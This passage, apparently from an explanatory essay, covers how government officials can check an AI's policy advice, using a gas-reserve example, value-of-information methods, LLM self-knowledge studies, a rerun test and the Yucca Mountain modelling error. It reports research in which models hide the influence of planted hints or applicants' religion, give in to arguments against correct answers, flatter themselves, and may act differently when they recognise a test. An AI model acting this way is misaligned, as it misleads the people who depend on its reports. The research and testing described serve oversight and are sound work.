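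But checking in sequence takes longer. If exact checks of p and r take a month each, doing them one after the other delays the reserve by an extra month when r turns out to be 0.7. This delay costs about 13 million euros on average, and checking in sequence gives the government a 20 per cent chance of saving the fee for checking p. The government should therefore order both checks at once unless that fee is more than about 64 million euros.

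### The cheapest order for a chain of premises

Some arguments fail if any premise is false. An official who wants to find a false premise in such an argument, or confirm that there is none, should divide the cost of checking each premise by the chance that it is false, then check the premises in order from the lowest ratio to the highest. *Time-critical testing and search problems* (2021) credits this rule to three researchers who found it independently in the 1960s.

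Suppose premise A takes 10 days to check and has a 20 per cent chance of being false, while premise B takes 2 days and has a 10 per cent chance. Dividing the days by the chance of being false gives 10 ÷ 0.2 = 50 for A and 2 ÷ 0.1 = 20 for B, so B comes first. The official then needs 2 + 0.9 × 10 = 11 days on average. Starting with A, the premise more likely to be false, would take 10 + 0.8 × 2 = 11.6 days.

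The proof compares two neighbours in a longer list. Let c be the cost of checking a premise and q its chance of being false. The official reaches premises i and j only if all the earlier ones are true, which has some probability R. The expected cost of the two checks is:

i first: R × [c_i + (1 − q_i) × c_j]

j first: R × [c_j + (1 − q_j) × c_i]

The first line minus the second is R × (q_j × c_i − q_i × c_j), which is negative when c_i ÷ q_i is smaller than c_j ÷ q_j. Swapping i and j does not affect the cost of earlier checks, or of later ones, which the official reaches only if both i and j are true. So swapping any neighbours that are in the wrong order saves money, and enough swaps turn any list into the one the rule gives.

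The gas reserve is a chain of this kind if p and r are the only uncertain estimates, because the government should build only if p is not 0.1 and r is not 0.2. The rule compares the cost of checking r divided by 0.20 with the cost of checking p divided by 0.25, which gives the 80 per cent condition again.

Nobody knows exactly how likely each premise is to be false, but rough estimates are often enough. B should be checked before A as long as B's chance of being false is above 4 per cent. For closer cases, *Distributionally Robust k-of-n Sequential Testing* (2026) looks for the order with the lowest worst-case cost when each chance is known only as a range.

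The assumption that the premises are independent matters more. Suppose three premises each take a day to check. Two come from the same database, which has a 30 per cent chance of being wrong, and both are false if it is wrong and true if it is right. The third has a 20 per cent chance of being false. The rule puts the two database premises first, but if the first proves true, the second must be true too, and checking it wastes a day. Ünlüyurt (2025), in *Sequential testing problem*, reports that finding the best order is NP-complete when premises are dependent, which means that no known method solves every case quickly. A quick method can find an order whose average cost is never more than four times the minimum.

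A similar rule would suit an analyst who knows that the AI's total is wrong and is looking for the figure responsible. *A Comparison of Decision Analysis and Expert Rules for Sequential Diagnosis* (2013) derives the same ratio for a machine with exactly one broken part, using the probability that each part is the broken one.

Other arguments have spare supports. If a conclusion stands as long as one of several premises is true, the official should look for a true one, in increasing order of cost divided by the chance of being true. If it needs at least k of n premises, the official should next check one that is among the first k on this list and also among the first n − k + 1 on the list for finding false premises. The two lists always overlap. (Ünlüyurt gives this rule with the lists the other way round, which would contradict the rule for chains.)

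These rules assume that checks are never wrong. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) analyses a person who questions a language model and can make mistakes when checking its answers. Each extra check makes the person less likely to accept a false claim, but also less likely to accept a true one, so a review can be too long as well as too short. If each check wrongly rejects a true premise 5 per cent of the time, a recommendation with 20 true premises will pass all 20 checks only 36 per cent of the time.

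### Choosing a set of checks

Officials who have to commission all their checks at once need to choose the best set they can afford. With 20 candidate premises, there are about a million possible sets. To value one set, an analyst has to work out the best decision for every combination of results, and 20 yes-or-no checks can produce about a million combinations.

Krause and Guestrin (2014) showed in *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models* that there is probably no fast, general way to choose the best set of checks. Even in probability models where the uncertain quantities influence one another through a simple branching network, this problem belongs to a class that computer scientists believe to be much harder than NP-complete problems. Just calculating the value of a given set is hard in a model where one hidden cause explains all the observations.

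These results describe the worst case as the number of premises grows. When the list is short, a computer can compare every possible set of checks. If officials can make only three checks out of 20, it has 1,140 sets to compare. Krause and Guestrin also found a fast exact method for chains in which each quantity depends directly only on its neighbours, such as hourly temperatures. In a test on DNA sequences, experts could answer six questions about where certain regions began and ended. Choosing the questions by the exact method led to 25 per cent fewer classification errors than choosing them greedily.

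A greedy method picks the best single check, then repeatedly adds whichever check improves the set most. It works well when checks have diminishing returns, meaning that a check never adds more to a larger set than to a smaller one. A theorem by Nemhauser and colleagues guarantees that in that case greedy selection achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the best set's value. In *Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models* (2012), Krause and Guestrin applied the theorem to choosing observations and proved that no fast method can guarantee more unless P = NP.

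When checks take different amounts of money or time, the natural greedy rule is to choose the one with the highest gain per euro or per day, but this can gain far less than the best choice. Suppose the budget is ten days, one check takes one day and gains 12 million euros, and another takes all ten and gains 100 million. The greedy rule picks the short check because it has the higher gain per day, which leaves the official too little time for the long one. Krause and Guestrin restore the 63 per cent guarantee by trying every set of three checks that fits the budget as a starting point and completing each greedily.

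The guarantee applies to reducing uncertainty, and only if the observations are independent once the quantities of interest are known. It does not apply to the value of a decision, which Krause and Guestrin proved need not have diminishing returns, since it may take several observations to justify a change of action. For example, an official choosing greedily would hire neither of the two 80 per cent panels, because neither is worth anything alone. L and C have the same problem. Switching to a measure of uncertainty would not solve it, because the official might then pay for a study of L by itself, which cannot change the decision. A practical compromise is to calculate the value of every pair of checks before choosing greedily, which takes 190 calculations for 20 premises. This can still miss a group of three checks that are valuable only together.

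### When to stop

A simple stopping rule is to act once the probability of the main conclusion passes a threshold. The computer scientists Adnan Darwiche and Arthur Choi proposed a way in 2010 to test whether the decision is likely to last. Their same-decision probability is the chance that the decision would stay the same if the remaining checks were made. Chen, Choi and Darwiche (2014), in *Algorithms and Applications for the Same-Decision Probability*, write it as:

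SDP = Σ_h [Pr(d | e, h) ≥ T] × Pr(h | e)

Here d is the conclusion, e is the evidence so far, T is the threshold for acting on the conclusion, and h is a possible set of results from the remaining checks. The expression in square brackets equals 1 if the conclusion would still pass the threshold and 0 otherwise.

In one of their examples, a company acts on a suspected computer intrusion if the probability of an intrusion is at least 55 per cent. It has four sensors, two weak and two stronger. If the two weak sensors have raised an alarm, the probability of an intrusion is 60 per cent and the company should act. But the same-decision probability is only 53 per cent, because the decision will stay the same only if the strongest sensor also raises an alarm. If the two stronger sensors have raised an alarm, the probability of an intrusion is 74 per cent, and no reading from the weak sensors can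 reverse the decision.

The distance between a conclusion's probability and the decision threshold is not a reliable guide to how likely further observations are to reverse the decision. Chen and colleagues give two cases with a threshold of 50 per cent. In the first, the conclusion has a probability of 77.5 per cent, but there is a 22 per cent chance that further observations would reverse the decision. In the second, the probability is only 59.9 per cent, but no further observation could reverse the decision.

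For the gas reserve, the same-decision probability is 62.5 per cent before any checks. It rises to 100 per cent after exact checks show that p is 0.3 and r is 0.7, because even the worst remaining values give 0.30 × 8 × 0.70 − 1.6 = +0.08 billion euros. The official can then stop checking. Chen and colleagues use a similar shortcut in their program, which skips a branch of possible results if even the most unfavourable ones could not change the decision, or if even the most favourable could not restore it. On a chess dataset with 30 unknowns and 1.6 billion combinations, the program finished in about 16 seconds.

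The same-decision probability ignores how much a wrong decision would cost. If r has a 1 per cent chance of being 0.2, the engineers' test has a 99 per cent chance of leaving the decision to build unchanged, yet it costs 2 million euros and avoids an expected loss of 6 million. The measure is therefore most useful at 100 per cent, because further checks are then worthless. Below that, the official needs to compare the value of checking with its cost.

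*Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (2026) gives a stopping rule for people who read documents before a yes-or-no decision. They should read another document only while its expected value exceeds the cost of reading it. That value cannot exceed the value of perfect information, and a document with no relevant evidence is worth nothing. Suppose learning the value of p from an archive would be worth 150 million euros, but each document has only a one-in-a-million chance of being relevant. Reading one is then worth at most 150 euros. However, a rule that considers only the next document has the same weakness as greedy selection and can stop before enough evidence has accumulated.

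A rule that waits for certainty can keep checking for too long. In *Efficient Test-Time Scaling for Fact Checking with Large Language Models* (Prakash, 2026), one model generated lines of reasoning about a claim and another scored them. The program stopped when the leading verdict was ahead of its rival by 0.15, or after 15 attempts. Compared with always making 15 attempts, this saved 39 per cent of the work on one dataset and 52 per cent on another. Accuracy fell by 2.4 percentage points on the first and rose by half a point on the second. Without the limit of 15, one claim went through 1,827 scored attempts and the lead was still only 0.0003. An official who keeps asking for evidence until one side clearly wins may face the same problem when the evidence is evenly balanced.

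### Experiments with language models

A fixed checking budget gives less assurance about a longer AI report. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, calculated how much confidence a reader should gain when a random sample of claims contains no errors. Suppose a report has a 50 per cent chance of being fully reliable and otherwise contains two false claims. If it has 10 claims and a checker finds no errors in five of them, the chance that it is fully reliable rises to 82 per cent. If it has 80 claims, the same result raises the chance only to 53 per cent, because five checks would miss both false claims, if they were there, 88 per cent of the time. To reach 80 per cent, the checker would need to examine 40 of the 80 claims and find no errors.

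Bańka and Chudziak confirmed these figures with claims from two fact-checking datasets. They built the test to match their assumptions, so it shows mainly that the calculation is right. They also treated all claims as equally important. An official who can narrow 80 claims down to the ten that the recommendation depends on gets much more from five checks, provided the list of ten is correct.

Many systems instead choose what to check by how uncertain the model seems. Yang (2026), in *Heteroskedastic Signals in Budgeted LLM Verification*, tested this on programming and maths problems, measuring uncertainty by the probabilities that three small or older models gave to their own words. One method compared all answers with a single uncertainty threshold. Another adjusted itself based on the results. A third divided the answers into four groups by the expected cost of checking and gave each group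 its own threshold. The table shows the percentage of checked answers that were wrong when the budget was 10 per cent of the cost of checking everything. A higher percentage is better because checking a correct answer finds no error.

| Task and model | Random choice | Single threshold | Learning method | Threshold per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming, LLaMA3-8B | 63 | 71 | 69 | 88 |
| Programming, Qwen3-8B | 55 | 64 | 60 | 67 |
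| Programming, GPT-4o-mini | 51 | 51 | 52 | 59 |
| Maths, LLaMA3-8B | 61 | 85 | 73 | 80 |
| Maths, Qwen3-8B | 24 | 52 | 36 | 32 |

The learning method did worse than the simple threshold in four of the five cases. Yang attributes this mostly to the uncertainty score, which can be informative for one kind of answer and nearly useless for another. Among Qwen3-8B's programming answers, the quarter that took the most resources to check had the most errors, 71 per cent, but the score was poor at identifying them. Separate thresholds helped on programming but worsened maths results at this budget by as much as 20 percentage points. Yang proposes trying both methods on a sample first and using separate thresholds only if they help.

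Confidence scores in an AI's policy report could easily be unreliable to different degrees for different kinds of premise. A stated confidence of 80 per cent may be accurate for dates and much too high for forecasts. An official who ranks both on one scale would then assign too many checkers to the dates. A few trial checks of each kind of premise would show whether the scores are comparable.

*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to control errors without assuming that the AI's confidence scores are accurate. An expert reviews every decision below a confidence threshold and a small random share of the rest. An error found in a random check raises the threshold sharply, because it represents many errors that were not reviewed, while an error found below the threshold lowers it slightly. Over time, the share of errors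 that escape review settles at a chosen level even if the scores are bad, but bad scores mean the expert has to review more decisions.

This works for a long stream of decisions, such as screening requests to a chatbot. With a random check rate of 5 per cent and an adjustment step of 0.05, the share of missed errors is guaranteed to be within 40 ÷ n of the target, where n is the expected number of errors. A margin of ten percentage points therefore requires 400 expected errors. A ministry that asks an AI for a dozen major recommendations a year would have too few errors for the guarantee to be useful.

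Elaborate ways of dividing a budget often do little better than simple ones. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), people checked 200 of GPT-5.5's answers to estimate its accuracy on a large test. Splitting the checks equally among confidence levels gave a typical error of 4.56 percentage points. Splitting them in proportion to the number of answers at each level reduced the error to 2.46 points, and the ideal split would have given 2.41. The adaptive method in *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) needed up to 22.7 per cent fewer human labels than an equal split in simulations, but only 4.5 per cent fewer in a real survey.

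The larger gains come from leaving some things unchecked. *BudgetVerify* (2026) chose between no check, a light check and a full recalculation for each answer to a set of financial questions. For all six models it tested, the first checks improved accuracy a lot and later, more intensive ones added less and less. Unnecessary checks can even lower accuracy. In *Think Again or Think Longer?* (2026), a model scored 76.3 per cent on maths problems when it rechecked about half its answers and 75.5 per cent when it rechecked them all. Rechecking everything turned more than twice as many correct answers into wrong ones as rechecking half did.

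Officials might ask an AI to divide the budget, but current models differ greatly in how well they judge when a check is worth its price. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026) gave five models 74 situations in which they could pay for a test before acting. In 32 of them, the best choice was to skip the test. In one of these, the test cost 0.30 and would have saved only about 0.05. Claude Sonnet 5 paid for a test in 29 of the 32 situations, Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26, GPT-6 Luna in 13 and GPT-5.6 Sol in none. GPT-5.6 Sol also chose the right test in all 42 situations where testing was worthwhile. The costs and probabilities in these situations were known, but an official with a 200-page policy report would first have to estimate them.

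## Can the AI say which premises its advice depends on?

An official could skip much of this work by asking the AI which premises its advice depends on. This can mean which premises the written argument needs, which anyone can work out from the text. For example, the argument for the gas reserve fails if the chance of a supply cut is below 20 per cent. It can also mean which inputs would change the AI's recommendation if they were different. The official cannot learn this from the report, because the AI might have recommended the reserve even if its briefing had put the chance at 10 per cent.

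The two answers can differ because a model can reach a recommendation in one way and justify it in another. It may recommend the reserve because most of the energy papers in its training data favour reserves, or because the briefing mentions that the minister has promised one. It may then write a cost-benefit argument that includes neither reason.

It matters what influenced the AI because its report contains many judgments that nobody has time to redo, such as which countries count as comparable and which alternatives deserve a mention. If the minister's promise can change the recommendation, it may have affected those judgments too. If officials could check every premise and redo the inference, they could tell whether the argument was sound without knowing what had influenced the AI.

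### Asking what would change the answer

Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, tested whether models can name a change that would reverse their answer. They used three yes-or-no tasks that were small enough to map completely:

- Does a person earn more than $50,000 a year, given their age and education?
- Does a house cost more than $1.5 million, given its floor area and its numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors?
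- Does a person have heart disease, given their age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol?

Each task had between 1,600 and 1,936 possible cases. The researchers put every case to each of seven models, so they knew exactly where each model's answer switched. For each case, they also asked the model to change the details so that it would give the opposite answer.

They scored these alterations on two measures. Validity is the share of alterations that reversed the answer when they gave the model the altered case in a new session. Minimality is how close a valid alteration came to the smallest one that would have worked. They measured the excess change as a share of the greatest possible distance between two cases.

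When there was no limit on the size of the change, the models usually named one that worked, with an average validity of 97 per cent on the income task, but the changes were far too large. When asked how a cheaper house could pass $1.5 million, OpenAI's o3 proposed the biggest house the task allowed in 46 per cent of cases. A house that big would obviously cost more, so the reader learns almost nothing about the point at which o3's prediction changes.

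When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would work, average validity on the income task fell to 36 per cent. The models now made changes so cautious that their answers usually stayed the same. The table shows o3's results:

| Task | Overshoot, any change | Overshoot, smallest change | Exactly right, any change | Exactly right, smallest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 16% | 2% | 4% | 26% |
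| House prices | 42% | 1% | 0% | 24% |
| Heart disease | 50% | 2% | 0% | 18% |

The overshoot figures cover only the changes that worked. All of o3's changes worked when it could make any change, but only about 40 per cent did when it had to find the smallest one.

An AI can mislead an official by understating or overstating how much its advice depends on a premise. Suppose it puts the chance of a cut at 30 per cent and would stop recommending the reserve if that chance fell below 20 per cent. If it tells the official that the chance would have to fall to 2 per cent, the advice looks much safer than it is. If it says 28 per cent, the advice looks too fragile, and the official may pay for a study to find out whether the chance is 28 or 30 per cent.

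Mayne and colleagues found that random variation explained little of the failure. When they reworded the income task 50 times for Llama 3.3 70B, 91 per cent of its failed changes failed under every wording. The reasoning models could measure distance, picking the nearest of four cases at least 98 per cent of the time. But in 30 samples of DeepSeek-R1 70B's written reasoning, the model never explicitly tried to predict its own answer, and it often wrote as if some other system were making the decision. Telling it to predict its own answer raised its validity on house prices only from 21 to 23 per cent. The researchers point out that standard training never rewards a model for predicting what it would do in a separate session.

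The seven models came out between June 2024 and April 2025, so all of them are old by now. Validity also counts all failed changes the same, though some may have been almost large enough. On the other hand, the tasks had at most four inputs, and a policy report has far more.

### Do newer models do better?

Newer models still make simple mistakes about themselves. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) asked 18 models nine kinds of question, including whether a given edit would change their answer. In one example, Grace weighs 125 pounds, Alex weighs 2 pounds less than four times as much, and the model has to find their combined weight, which is 623 pounds. The edit added a note that Alex's recorded weight was 497 pounds, one pound less than the problem implies. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both predicted that they would ignore the note. In separate runs,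 GPT-5.5 changed its answer to 622 in 9 out of 10 attempts and Gemini 3.1 Pro in all 10. Claude Opus 4.7 made the same prediction and changed its answer in only 3 of 10.

Another example is closer to an official's problem because it asks which part of a text matters most. Two people assemble a 360-piece puzzle at 6 pieces a minute, and the model has to say how many hours they need. The prompt also includes an instruction to give a smaller number than the calculation suggests. Opus 4.7 named this instruction as the part whose removal would change its answer most, but it had been ignoring the instruction. Removing it didn't change the answer in any of five runs, while removing the request for an answer in hours changed the answer in all five.

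Zeng and colleagues compared each model with a rule that always predicts the model's usual behaviour. This comparison is needed because a model whose answers rarely change can score well by always predicting "no change". The best model, DeepSeek-V3.1, beat the rule by an average of only 0.147 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Models may also know little about themselves in particular. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked models how often they would do things like give in to pushback, then measured what they did. The correlation between prediction and behaviour was 0.04. It rose to 0.24 when the models could see the exact test items, but asking about "capable AI agents in general" predicted their behaviour just as well, with a correlation of 0.28. Questions about the model itself also drew more flattering answers. An official who asks whether the minister's promise affected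 the advice should therefore not rely much on a "no".

Ordinary explanations do help predict how a model would answer similar questions. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) had 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, answer questions such as whether a patient has heart disease and explain their answers. Five other models then predicted each model's answer about a similar case, with and without reading its explanation. The explanations eliminated between 11 and 37 per cent of the predictors' mistakes. A model's own explanations also helped slightly more than those of other models that had given the same answer, which suggests some self-knowledge.

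But between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it drove straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to drive on and said it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. Explanations helped least on moral dilemmas, where they eliminated 6 per cent of the predictors' mistakes, and most on diabetes, where they eliminated 43 per cent. Policy advice involves both forecasts and value judgments, and an official may learn more from the AI's reasons for the forecasts.

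Training can improve self-reports. In *Self-Interpretability* (2025), researchers trained GPT-4o to make choices with particular preferences, such as how much weight to give each feature of a product. The weights it later reported correlated at 0.54 with the ones it used. Better prompting is less reliable. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) told ten older open models to identify the key evidence before editing a text to reverse their own verdict. The edits then looked more like the reasons people give, but they reversed the verdict less often. Without this step, performance rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size.

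The reasoning a model writes before answering has similar gaps. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that when reasoning models relied on a planted hint, they mentioned it less than 20 per cent of the time. In *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues accept that a model may need written reasoning to solve a hard problem, but note that the text can still leave out something that affected the answer.

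### The rerun test

Anyone who can run the model can change a premise and see what happens, which makes the model's prediction unnecessary. A rerun test has six steps:

1. Write a briefing that states the premises, the options and the form of the answer, such as "build" or "do not build" followed by reasons.
2. Run it many times, each time in a fresh session, and count how often the AI recommends building.
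3. Change one premise by enough to reverse the argument. Also change anything else in the briefing that implies the old value.
4. Run the new briefing the same number of times, again in fresh sessions.
5. Do the same with a harmless change, such as a different name for the port.
6. Compare the three rates.

Fresh sessions matter because a model that can see its earlier recommendation may stick to it. Step 3 is easy to get wrong. If the briefing says that three of ten comparable countries had a supply cut, an official who lowers the chance of a cut from 30 to 10 per cent must also change "three of ten" to "one of ten". If the AI came up with the 30 per cent itself, the official first has to add that figure to the briefing and check that this doesn't change the recommendation.

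Suppose the briefing also mentions that the minister has promised a reserve, and the official gets these results from 30 runs of each version:

| Version of the briefing | Should the advice change? | Runs that recommend building |
|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 27 |
| The port has a different name | No | 26 |
| The reserve would prevent 20 per cent of the loss, not 60 | Yes | 3 |
| The chance of a cut is 10 per cent, not 30 | Yes | 25 |
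| No mention of the minister's promise | No | 12 |

In both the third and fourth versions, the net benefit of building falls to −0.6 billion euros, so a model that followed the formula would reject the reserve.

Each version of the briefing needs to be run repeatedly, because a model that recommends building in 90 per cent of runs will give different answers in two runs of the same briefing 18 per cent of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). An official who ran each version once could easily mistake such a difference for an effect of the changed premise. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) makes the same objection to studies that judge an explanation by a single run.

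With 30 runs of each version, chance alone produces a gap of five runs or more about one time in twenty. The drop from 27 to 25 could therefore easily be chance, but the drops to 12 and 3 are far too large for that. An official who tests 20 premises by this standard should expect about one false alarm, and should repeat the test for any surprising result.

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) automated this kind of test. One AI looked for odd behaviour in another, then edited the prompt to find the cause, running each edited prompt 30 times. In one case, Gemma-3-27B was asked to explain a short program containing a function called randomNum(max, min), and in 26 of 30 runs it misstated the range of numbers the function returns. When the investigating AI renamed the two inputs "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 runs, so the original names had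 misled the model.

The researchers counted an edit as having an effect if it moved the rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as having no effect if it moved the rate by 15 points or less. A full investigation of 5 to 15 edits cost about one or two dollars. Testing long policy briefings would cost more, but it would still take little of the officials' time, which is usually scarcer than money for verification.

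### Which changes ought to flip an answer?

Whether a high flip rate is good or bad depends on what changed. *The Paradox of Robustness* (Chun and Elkins, 2026) tested eight models with changes that should alter their decisions and changes that should not. The models had to apply fixed rules in medicine, finance and education. In one case, a mortgage applicant has a credit score of 672 and the rules require 680, so the model should refuse. Raising the score to 700 should change that decision, but adding a moving story about housing insecurity should not.

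The stories had almost no effect. The researchers compared them with neutral passages of about the same length, because a longer prompt alone might affect the answer. When they changed the evidence instead, the models passed the test 82 per cent of the time. Without this second result, the first could mean only that the models refused everybody. However, seven of the eight models obeyed an added sentence telling them to approve the application regardless.

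Models are less steady when no rule settles the answer. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested four models from 2024 and early 2025 on nearly 3,000 personal disputes from an internet forum, asking who was at fault. Small edits, such as changing the weather in the story, flipped 7.5 per cent of verdicts. That is mostly noise, because 4 to 13 per cent of verdicts changed even when the story stayed the same. Retelling the same dispute from another point of view flipped 24.3 per cent. A verdict that depends on who tells the story is hard to defend, although a model might reasonably treat the narrator's tone as a clue to what happened.

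The form of the question had an even larger effect. When the researchers asked for the explanation before the verdict, or moved the instructions to another part of the prompt, the verdicts agreed only 68 per cent of the time. If an official changes a premise and also switches from asking for "build" or "do not build" to asking for open advice, either change could explain a different answer. Verdicts were also more likely to flip in cases where the model had given different answers to the same prompt. If only 17 of 30 runs of the original briefing recommend building, the advice is close to evenly split before any premise is changed.

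Counterarguments are harder to classify, because a good one ought to change the AI's answer. Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026), in *Who Flips?*, avoided this difficulty by using exam questions with known answers. After a model had answered correctly, they showed it a coherent argument for a wrong option. The models abandoned between 17.5 per cent (Qwen3.5-35B) and 97.3 per cent (the small Llama-3.1-8B) of their correct answers. GPT-5.1 abandoned 23.4 per cent, rising to 30.4 per cent when the prompt attributed the argument to the model itself. The researchers had switched off the models' reasoning modes, which may have made them easier to persuade.

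Nobody knows the right answer about the gas reserve, so when the AI changes its recommendation after a counterargument, an official cannot tell from that alone whether the argument was good or the AI was just being agreeable. One way to check is to give the AI equally fluent arguments for and against building. If it agrees with both, its agreement is weak evidence that either argument is good.

### Reading the results

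In the invented example, the AI's recommendation changes with the share of the loss that the reserve prevents, as its argument implies it should. The official can test this more closely by trying intermediate values. The formula puts the threshold at 40 per cent, so if the AI switches at about 40, its recommendation and its argument agree. If it switches as soon as the share falls to 55, it is probably counting some cost or risk that the report leaves out. Neither result shows whether the true share is 60 per cent, and only the engineers can help with that question.

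The AI cites the chance of a cut as a premise but ignores it. It may have disbelieved the new figure, as Opus 4.7 mostly did with the note about Alex's weight, or it may have had an unstated reason for building. The reasons it gives in the 25 runs can help to show which. If it repeats the 10 per cent figure and calculates a loss of 0.6 billion euros but still recommends the reserve, then it accepted the figure and something else outweighed it.

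*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) argues that a statement doesn't belong in an explanation if negating it leaves the answer unchanged. That is a reasonable rule for explaining the AI's behaviour, but the official still needs to check the chance of a cut. If the true chance is 10 per cent, building is a mistake whatever the AI recommends. The test shows only that the AI would have recommended building either way, so its recommendation is no evidence that a cut is likely enough to justify the cost.

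The minister's promise affects the advice but isn't mentioned in the argument. Arcuschin and colleagues found real cases of this in hiring, lending and university admissions. When they added one sentence about an applicant's religion to otherwise identical loan applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. Where the decision changed, the model cited religion as a reason only 12 per cent of the time. In one pair of applications, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as disqualifying in one and an acceptable risk in the other.

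Detecting effects of this size took up to 2,500 applications, each in two versions. If a briefing leads to "build" 90 per cent of the time, an official would need about 1,000 runs of each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 3.7-point shift. A shift that small matters to a bank with thousands of applicants, but it will rarely decide a single recommendation. Thirty runs are enough to detect an effect as large as the promise's.

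The official then has to decide whether the promise is a legitimate reason. If breaking it would do real harm, the argument should include that harm so that people can dispute it. Otherwise, the official should delete the sentence about the promise and ask the AI to redo the whole analysis, including the estimates. Without that sentence, the AI recommends the reserve in only 12 of 30 runs, and its figure for the chance of a cut may also be lower.

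### What reruns cannot show

A rerun test covers one model and one briefing, so the results may not hold after the provider updates the model. Like one-way sensitivity analysis, it also misses premises that change the advice only when they are changed together. And the official has to think of a factor before testing it. Arcuschin and colleagues had a language model suggest candidates after reading a sample of the applications, which helps, but such a list may still be incomplete.

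The model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Mayne, Kang and colleagues occasionally saw signs of such recognition in their experiments. The model can't see the other runs when each one uses a fresh session, but it may still recognise the test from an unrealistic figure or a briefing that nobody would plausibly have written. Officials can reduce the risk by using realistic values and formatting the test like their ordinary requests.

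Rerunning the AI cannot rule out that its advice depends on an unspoken suspicion that it is being tested. Karvonen and colleagues give this as an example of a cause with no clean counterfactual, because no known edit removes the suspicion and leaves everything else the same. Tools that read a model's internal activity might one day detect such causes. The researchers tried three of these tools on behaviour whose causes they could check, and none helped Claude Opus 4.8 predict which edits would change another model's behaviour. It is also unknown how far these results apply to an AI that has a reason to hide what drives its advice.

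## Can these tests find an error in the AI's model as well as in its inputs?

A rerun test can show that the AI's recommendation follows its own formula, but the formula may be wrong. Suppose the AI forgot that companies already store gas, and that in a supply cut this gas would prevent 40 per cent of the loss. Everything else in its report is correct. A cut would cost 10 billion euros if nobody had any gas in store, and the reserve would prevent 60 per cent of whatever loss remained. The correct formula has one more term, s, the share of the loss that private storage already prevents:

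Net benefit = p × L × (1 − s) × r − C

0.30 × 10 × 0.60 × 0.60 − 1.2 = −0.12 billion euros

The government should not build the reserve, but officials could check all four of the AI's numbers and find nothing wrong with them:

| Estimate | Result of the check | Threshold by the AI's formula | Correct threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a cut, p | 0.30, as the AI said | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Loss from a cut, L | 10 billion euros, as the AI said | 6.67 billion | 11.1 billion |
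| Share of the loss prevented, r | 0.60, as the AI said | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| Cost of the reserve, C | 1.2 billion euros, as the AI said | 1.8 billion | 1.08 billion |

Every number supports the recommendation under the AI's threshold but would not under the correct one. Varying all four at once does not reveal the error, because s is not among them. Once the four numbers are certain, the calculated value of any further check is zero. An economist might still find the error by asking whether the 10 billion is the loss with or without private storage, but one who only checks the figure as the AI defined it will confirm it.

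Leaving out a factor amounts to fixing it at one value, here zero. In *Sensitivity auditing*, a talk at the European Commission, Saltelli (2011) pointed out that modellers learn nothing about the importance of variables they keep fixed. A range that is too narrow has a similar effect. If the AI's range for r goes no lower than 0.50, r looks harmless, even if engineers know that it could fall below the threshold. An AI that supplies both the formula and the ranges can make all these mistakes at once, and a sensitivity analysis that uses that formula and those ranges will repeat them.

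### Yucca Mountain

For decades the US government studied Yucca Mountain, in the Nevada desert, as a place to bury highly radioactive waste. Rainwater seeping down to the waste, about 300 metres below the surface, could carry radioactive material away, so the amount of seepage mattered a great deal.

The case became a standard warning about sensitivity analysis. According to *What do I make of your Latinorum?* (Saltelli, Guimarães Pereira and colleagues, 2012), the safety model had 286 sub-models and assumed that water flowed through the rock at 0.02 to 1 millimetre a year. Researchers then found chlorine-36 from atmospheric nuclear tests at the depth of the planned repository, which suggested a flow of about 3 metres a year. In his earlier talk, Saltelli had called a sensitivity analysis over the original range "useless" if the higher figure was right.

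The 3 metres cannot be the average flow, because it is about 18 times the rainfall. Tyler (2020), in *Are Arid Regions Always that Appropriate for Waste Disposal?*, puts the rainfall at roughly 165 millimetres a year. The 3 metres may be a speed instead. The official *Chlorine-36 Validation Study at Yucca Mountain, Nevada* describes signs that small amounts of water had sunk 200 to 300 metres in 50 years, or 4 to 6 metres a year. Water can trickle down a crack that fast even if the average flow through the mountain is only a few millimetres a year.

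Scientists also disagree about the chlorine. Los Alamos National Laboratory reported it, but a follow-up by the US Geological Survey and another laboratory did not confirm the finding. In a third study, *Bomb-Pulse Chlorine-36 at the Proposed Yucca Mountain Repository Horizon*, the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, found one sample above the accepted threshold for bomb fallout. The study had too few samples for a firm conclusion and could not explain why the laboratories disagreed. Tyler says the work stopped in 2006 because the funding ended.

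Even without the chlorine, there is good evidence that the early ranges were too low. *Unsaturated flow modeling in performance assessments for the Yucca Mountain disposal system* (Rechard, Birkholzer and colleagues, 2014), a history by scientists from US national laboratories and a university, lists the figures the project used. For the present climate, the 1984 assessment used 0.1 and 0.5 millimetres a year, and the 1995 assessment used two alternative ranges, 0.01 to 0.05 and 0.5 to 2. Later modelling put the average at 5 to 10 millimetres. The 1984 assessment did try 5 and 20 millimetres, but for a wetter future climate. The project's sensitivity analyses also usually identified water flow as important.

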